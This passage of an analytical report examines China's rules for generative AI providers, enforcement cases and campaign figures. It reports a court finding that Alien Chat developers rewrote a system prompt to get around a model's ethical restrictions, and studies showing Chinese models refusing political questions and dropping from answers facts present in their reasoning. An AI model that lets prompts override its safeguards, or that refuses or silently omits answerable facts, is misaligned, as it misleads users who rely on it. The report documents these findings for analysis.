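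The draft gave providers three months to prevent a repeat through retraining or similar methods. The final text has no deadline. A fixed period would have been easy to enforce, but no amount of retraining can guarantee that a model will never generate similar content again. Providers now have more flexibility but somewhat less certainty, since a regulator can decide afterwards that a correction took too long.

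The draft's retraining duty was also broader, applying to any output that did not conform to the Measures, while Article 14 covers "illegal content" (违法内容). But Article 14 added a duty to report such content to the authorities, with no exception for minor cases and no deadline.

Article 14 also deals with users who exploit the service for illegal activities. The provider must warn them, restrict their functions, or suspend or end their access, as the law and the user agreement allow. Of these measures, the draft listed only suspension and termination. The provider must also keep records and report the matter. In 2024, TC260 required providers to take measures such as suspension after three consecutive illegal or unhealthy inputs, or five in one day. The 2025 standard lets each provider choose its own limits but requires it to publish them.

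### Where the duty to employ reviewers comes from

The Interim Measures do not require providers to employ moderators. They mention only one group of workers at a provider, the annotators in Article 8, who prepare data during development. Article 14 applies once a provider "discovers" (发现) illegal content, but the Measures do not specify who should look for it.

Older binding rules fill part of this gap. The 2022 recommendation rules, which also cover generative algorithms, require specialist staff suited to the scale of the service. The deep synthesis rules require companies to review inputs and outputs but let them do so by technical or manual means, so software can do much of the review. The 2021 Opinions call for more human reviewers, but they address website platforms.

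TC260-003 explicitly requires generative AI providers to appoint "monitoring personnel" (监看人员) and to use what these staff find to improve the quality and safety of the output. The 2025 standard repeats the requirement in almost identical words. The number of monitoring staff must match the scale of the service ("监看人员数量应与服务规模相匹配" in the State Administration for Market Regulation's Chinese text), but neither document sets a number, ratio or formula.

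According to a note in both texts, these employees' duties include following national policy and collecting and analysing complaints from third parties. The note does not require them to read users' conversations or approve answers before users see them, so they may not be moderators in the usual sense. Such checks would be impractical for a chatbot that replies in seconds. Human review is much stricter during training, when a person must approve every item of safety data.

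The 2025 standard also explains how to check compliance. Assessors examine the provider's staffing requirements, compare the number of staff with the scale of the service, and look for records of improvements that resulted from monitoring. They also interview staff to see whether they understand their duties. The standard gives no formula for team size, so assessors must judge whether a team is large enough.

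These texts do not show how many people providers employ to monitor their services. The standard requires companies to disclose their service's limitations, a summary of its models and the personal information it collects, but not the size of their monitoring team. A company's total number of content reviewers would not be enough, because a company with both a chatbot and a social network may include people who check users' posts. An outsider can't tell whether "matching the scale of the service" means dozens of people or thousands without knowing how many staff monitor each AI service and how many users or conversations they cover.

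### Labels and companion services

Article 12 of the Interim Measures requires providers to label generated images and videos. Since 1 September 2025, they have also had to follow a mandatory standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025). It requires explicit labels that people can see or hear, such as a line of text, and implicit labels that software can read in a file's data. The labels help people and platforms recognise generated content after it leaves the service that made it.

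The second set of rules covers human-like companion services, which simulate a person's character and offer continuing emotional interaction. The CAC issued them on 10 April 2026 with the National Development and Reform Commission, the ministries of industry and public security, and the market regulator. They took effect on 15 July. Customer service, work and study assistants fall outside the rules if they do not involve such interaction.

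Unlike the Interim Measures, the companion rules use the term "main responsibility" explicitly. Article 9 requires providers to fulfil their main responsibility for safety (安全主体责任) by setting up systems for algorithm review, ethics review, content management and emergencies. They must also have content-management staff and technology suited to the type and scale of the service and the characteristics of its users. This makes it a binding duty to have staff who manage a chatbot's content, but the rule again doesn't specify how many.

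The rules also extend the provider's responsibility from the text of an answer to its effect on the user. Providers must not foster emotional dependence, and after every two hours of continuous use they must remind users to watch their time. If a user is clearly at risk of suicide or self-harm, the provider must intervene and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact. The provision does not specify whether a person or software must intervene, so it is unclear how many staff are needed around the clock. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's commentary, describes these duties as a move away from treating AI as a tool that passively outputs content.

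A companion service needs a safety assessment when it launches, when new technology changes it significantly, and when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. App stores must check that a service has completed its assessment and filing, and must refuse, suspend or remove apps that break the rules. On the day the rules took effect, Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reported that the major AI services Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao had recently announced that they were suspending their AI agent features. The timing suggests that the new duties influenced the decision, but it doesn't prove why the companies acted.

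## How are these duties enforced, and what effect do they have?

Chinese regulators can inspect an AI provider, order it to change its service, suspend the service and, under other laws, fine the company. In the cases they have published, they mostly used the milder powers, and the usual breach was a missing label or security assessment.

### Powers to inspect and punish

Article 19 of the Interim Measures lets the authorities inspect generative AI services. On request, a provider must explain its annotation rules, how its algorithms work, and the source, scale and types of its training data. It must also give inspectors technical and data support. Inspectors must keep trade secrets and personal information confidential.

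Article 16 divides supervision among eight kinds of authority, a list that was not in the April 2023 draft. Seven correspond to the agencies that signed the Measures. The eighth is the press and publication authority, which the Central Propaganda Department has run at the national level since 2018. This gives the Department a formal route to supervise generative AI, even though Article 16 does not name it. In the three administrative cases from 2026 described below, cyberspace authorities imposed all the penalties, and there is no sign that the Department used this route.

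Under Article 21, a provider that breaks the Measures faces the penalties in existing laws, including those on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Where no law or administrative regulation covers the breach, the authorities can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly and set a deadline for correction. If the company refuses to correct the breach or the case is serious, they can suspend the service. Breaches that are crimes go to the criminal courts.

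The draft went further. Han Kun's comparison shows that in serious cases the authorities could also have terminated the service, and would have fined the provider between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan. PwC's (2023) commentary on the final text attributes the deletions to an attempt to balance regulation with technological development. But the fine would have applied only where no other law did, so deleting it did not affect fines under other laws.

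The most relevant of those laws has since become much tougher. The Cybersecurity Law punishes network operators that fail to stop the spread of banned information, and until 2026 the maximum fine for this was 500,000 yuan. Amendments in force since 1 January 2026 raised it to 10 million:

| Case | Penalty for the company | Fine for those directly responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary breach | Correction order, warning or public criticism; possible fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan | None |
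| Refusal to correct, or serious circumstances | Fine of 500,000 to 2 million yuan; possible suspension, closure of the website or app, or loss of licence | 50,000 to 200,000 yuan |
| Especially serious consequences | Fine of 2 million to 10 million yuan, with the same further sanctions | 200,000 to 1 million yuan |

The amendments also added an article on AI that commits the state to supporting research, training data and computing power, and to strengthening risk monitoring and security supervision. It states policy and gives providers no specific new duty. Cowhig (2026), in *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence*, translates a newspaper commentary by the law professor Zou Xuegeng that includes the article.

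### From a summons to removal

Enforcement often begins with a summons (约谈), a meeting at which officials tell a company's managers what is wrong and what they expect. Officials usually then order the company to correct the problem, sometimes with a warning or a fine. If the company refuses or the breach is serious, the authorities can suspend the service, close it down or have app stores remove it.

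The authorities do not have to follow this order. In early 2023, before China had any rules specifically for generative AI services, they told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT on their platforms, according to Zhang's *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. Zhang also reports that Apple had to remove about a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store that summer, shortly before the Interim Measures took effect.

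Three actions from 2026 show how regulators now treat services that break the rules:

| Service | Breach | Legal basis | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jianying, Maoxiang and Jimeng AI, all owned by ByteDance (April) | Failed to label AI-generated content effectively | Cybersecurity Law; Interim Measures; labelling rules | Summons, correction order, warning and strict treatment of the staff responsible |
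| A Sichuan company's WeChat mini-program for chat and images (September) | No visible labels or labels in file data; no security assessment as required | Deep synthesis rules; labelling rules; security assessment rules | Order to take the mini-program offline |
| A Jiangsu company's two websites, which resold access to several models (September) | No security assessment | Interim Measures; security assessment rules | Correction order, warning and strict treatment of the staff responsible |

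The CAC announced the ByteDance case on 28 April. Jianying is a video editor whose international version is CapCut. Jiang's *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (2026) describes Maoxiang as an app for creating and talking to virtual characters, and Jimeng AI as an image and video generator. According to TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI generated content* (2026), the rules the products had broken included the Interim Measures. The CAC gave no details of the penalties on staff, Reuters reported, and it did not announce a fine.

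The other two cases come from a CAC notice of 15 September 2026, which describes ten breaches of cybersecurity, data and AI rules without fully naming the companies. The regulators imposed fines in six cases, all involving security failures or personal information. They fined neither AI company, though losing the mini-program may have cost the Sichuan company more than a small fine would have.

The Jiangsu case matters to the many businesses that build services on other companies' models. HexCode (2026) concludes in *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases* that these businesses can't assume the model's developer carries all the compliance duties. This fits the Interim Measures, whose definition of a provider does not depend on who trained the model. HexCode adds that some of these services may not need their own security assessment. An app that directly calls a model already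 on file can go through a simpler registration with the local CAC office.

The CAC did not say in any of these three cases that the service had generated a particular banned sentence, nor did it mention the producer clause in Article 9. Regulators can check whether a label or an assessment exists far more easily than they can judge millions of private conversations. At the end of the September notice, a CAC official still told companies to "切实履行主体责任", or earnestly fulfil their main responsibility.

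### What the campaign totals measure

The CAC also enforces its rules through special campaigns, in which local offices concentrate on one problem for a few weeks or months. Its "Qinglang" (清朗, "clear and bright") campaigns now run every year (The Next Web, *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation*, 2026). A campaign against the misuse of AI began in April 2025. In its first phase, the authorities dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, removed 960,000 items of content and acted against 3,700 accounts.

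The 2026 campaign was larger and was due to last four months. According to MLex's *China launches four-month crackdown targeting 'disorder' in AI applications* (2026), the first phase targeted unfiled models, weak review, unsafe training data and poor labelling. The second phase dealt mainly with what people made using AI, including false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation and content that harmed children.

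| | First phase (reported 6 July) | Second phase (reported 2 September) |
|---|---|---|
| Items of content removed | Over 6 million | Over 5.61 million |
| Accounts acted against | Over 26,000 | Over 49,000 |
| Services acted against | Over 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products | Over 2,400 websites and apps |

The September figures must cover the second phase alone, because two of the three totals are lower than the CAC's July figures.

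These totals don't show how many AI providers the authorities punished. The 49,000 accounts belonged to people and businesses posting on platforms such as Douyin, Weibo and WeChat. Six of the seven groups of examples in the CAC's September notice consist of social media accounts, including ones that posted invented disaster scenes, vulgar videos with celebrities' faces swapped in, or versions of *Journey to the West* rewritten with lurid plots.

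Only the seventh group consists of AI services. Several platforms hosted AI agents (customised chatbots) whose cover pictures, descriptions or generated dialogue contained obscene material or other content harmful to children. The CAC said those that refused to correct the problem faced a warning, a fine, removal or closure, but it did not say which service received which sanction.

By 30 June 2026, 988 generative AI services had completed filing and another 598 apps and functions had registered, according to TMTPost's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). These 1,586 equal about a ninth of the 14,000 products in the first-phase total, so most of those products must have been something else, such as unfiled services or individual agents on a larger platform.

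### What the chatbot companies changed

The CAC credits the campaign with changes at the companies that run the largest chatbots. In September it said that ByteDance (Doubao), Tencent (Yuanbao), Alibaba (Qwen) and Baidu (Ernie Bot) were strictly reviewing raw training material, restricting output that broke the rules and doing more to label generated content. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) repeated the claim in English.

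The July notice was more specific about other developers. Zhipu had built a review model to cross-check long conversations in which a user's intention changes partway through. MiniMax was blocking attempts to write viruses and phishing software. DeepSeek had added anomaly detection to its data collection and preparation to stop people from secretly manipulating the model with malicious samples.

App stores also check AI services before users can download them. Huawei's store now checks whether a generative AI app has completed its filing and whether it labels its content. Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo retest apps already in their stores. An unfiled service can therefore lose access to many Chinese phone users without any formal penalty on its developer.

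All of this comes from the regulator's own account of its campaign. The CAC published no error rates from before and after the changes, and it did not say which changes the companies had already planned. The account is good evidence of what regulators asked for, but weak evidence that the chatbots now generate less banned content.

### The Alien Chat prosecution

A criminal case in Shanghai had far heavier consequences than any of these administrative actions. In September 2025, the Xuhui District People's Court convicted two developers of the companion app Alien Chat of producing obscene materials for profit. It sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to 18 months. The app's users talked privately with AI characters, and some of the conversations were sexually explicit.

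The court's reasoning depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions an app gives its model before a user types anything. It found that the developers had written and altered these instructions to get around the model's ethical restrictions, which allowed the app to keep generating obscene text. The court therefore considered the developers to have produced the material themselves, even though users took part in every conversation. The developers appealed, arguing that they had changed the prompt to make the characters more lifelike and had not intended to produce pornography. The Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court heard the appeal on 14 January 2026 and adjourned without ruling.

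The trial court's view resembles Article 9, which also treats the company as the producer of what its model generates. But Article 9 is an administrative rule, and being a producer under it doesn't establish the intent that the criminal charge requires. If the appeal court decided that the prompt had an innocent purpose, the developers could still be producers under the Interim Measures without being guilty of this crime.

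Other offences could apply to providers that did less to encourage the output. In *Criminal compliance for AI-generated content*, Zeng and Wu warn that a provider that fails to filter harmful output may face criminal liability. They argue that when a user deliberately provokes the output, the provider's liability depends on its attitude to the user's conduct and on its own controls. Prosecutors may be able to rely on a presumption that the company knew what was happening. Zeng and Wu are lawyers who advise companies on risk, and they cite no cases showing how often prosecutors do this.

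### Heavy restraint or support for industry?

On one reading, these rules hold Chinese developers back. A provider must pass political tests, complete its filing before launch and keep monitoring its service afterwards. Zhang cites industry experts who feared that such a wide range of duties would hinder innovation. Investors also remembered the crackdown of 2020 to 2022, when regulators punished large technology firms with unusual speed.

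Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor, argues in a 2024 draft that the Interim Measures and local AI laws offer the public little protection and send the industry a strong signal of support. Zhang draws on Richard McAdams's theory that law can change behaviour without sanctions, by giving people information and helping them coordinate. Chinese officials take their cue from the top leadership, so companies study each new law for signs of how strictly officials will enforce it.

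According to Zhang, the provisions lawmakers leave out can be as informative as those they include. For years, Chinese technology firms raised foreign capital through a legal structure that regulators neither approved nor banned. When lawmakers dropped proposed restrictions on this structure from the final Foreign Investment Law in 2019, many investors took this as permission to keep using it. The deletion of the fine from the Interim Measures can be read the same way.

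Zhang also explains why the state would want to be lenient. It invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, which weakens its commitment to strict regulation. A slowing economy and American export controls on chips added to the pressure to help the industry. Zhang expects this leniency to give Chinese firms a short-term advantage, but warns that regulators may react too late to a serious accident.

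Some of the later evidence supports Zhang. Regulators found labelling failures in three ByteDance products almost eight months after the labelling rules took effect, and announced no fine. China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026) reports that generative AI had more than 700 million users in China by June 2026, up 98 million in six months. This growth counts against the idea that the rules have stifled the market, though the figures don't measure how many products companies abandoned or never attempted.

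Other evidence fits Zhang's argument less well. According to the same report, the authorities have drawn up around 20 AI-related regulations since June 2025. The tougher fines in the Cybersecurity Law and the 2026 rules on companion services also came after Zhang wrote. The companion rules protect users from dependence and self-harm, so it is hard to describe them as only a signal to investors.

The two readings conflict less than they first appear to, because Zhang describes a state that controls information strictly but regulates the industry leniently in other respects. A company may rarely be fined and still spend heavily on political testing, because it can't properly launch a public chatbot without a completed filing. Counting fines would therefore underestimate how much the rules affect what chatbots generate.

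### Do Chinese models refuse more political questions?

One possible effect of these duties is that Chinese models refuse more questions about Chinese politics than American models do. In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu (2026) put 145 such questions to Chinese models and to American models from the GPT and Llama families. DeepSeek refused 36% and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while the American models refused fewer than 3%. When Chinese models did respond, their answers also tended to be shorter and less accurate.

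The national standard allows a model to refuse no more than 5% of the questions it should answer. DeepSeek's 36% refusal rate does not mean that it would fail this standard, because Pan and Xu chose politically sensitive questions, many of which a Chinese provider might classify as ones its model should refuse.

Refusals are also only part of the difference, because a model can answer a question but leave out the sensitive facts. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025) compared DeepSeek's final answers to 646 politically sensitive prompts with the reasoning text it generated first. Sensitive material often appeared in the reasoning but was omitted or reworded in the answer.

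It is tempting to attribute these differences to the rule that makes providers responsible as producers, but at least three other causes could contribute:

- **Training data:** China's internet was heavily censored long before chatbots existed. A model trained on it may repeat official positions, or know little about some events, even if its developer adds no political controls.
- **Other rules:** The deep synthesis rules already required companies to review inputs and outputs, and the technical standards require models to refuse certain questions. These duties could produce many of the same refusals without Article 9.
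- **Company caution:** Nobody publishes a complete list of forbidden answers, and a political mistake could cost a company its service. It may therefore block more than any regulator has asked for.

The studies help to separate some of these causes. Pan and Xu found that the Chinese models still refused more often when the questions were in English, where the training data should include a wider range of views. In the DeepSeek study, material missing from the answers had often appeared in the model's reasoning, so a gap in its training data can't explain those omissions. Both results suggest that developers' choices after initial training play a large part, but they don't show whether developers made those choices because of Article 9, another rule or their own caution.

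A stronger test would compare versions of the same model from before and after August 2023, or a public chatbot with an internal version outside the scope of the Measures. The first comparison would be difficult because most Chinese chatbots opened to the general public only after the Measures took effect. The second would require access to systems that companies keep private, and it would be informative only if both versions had the same training.
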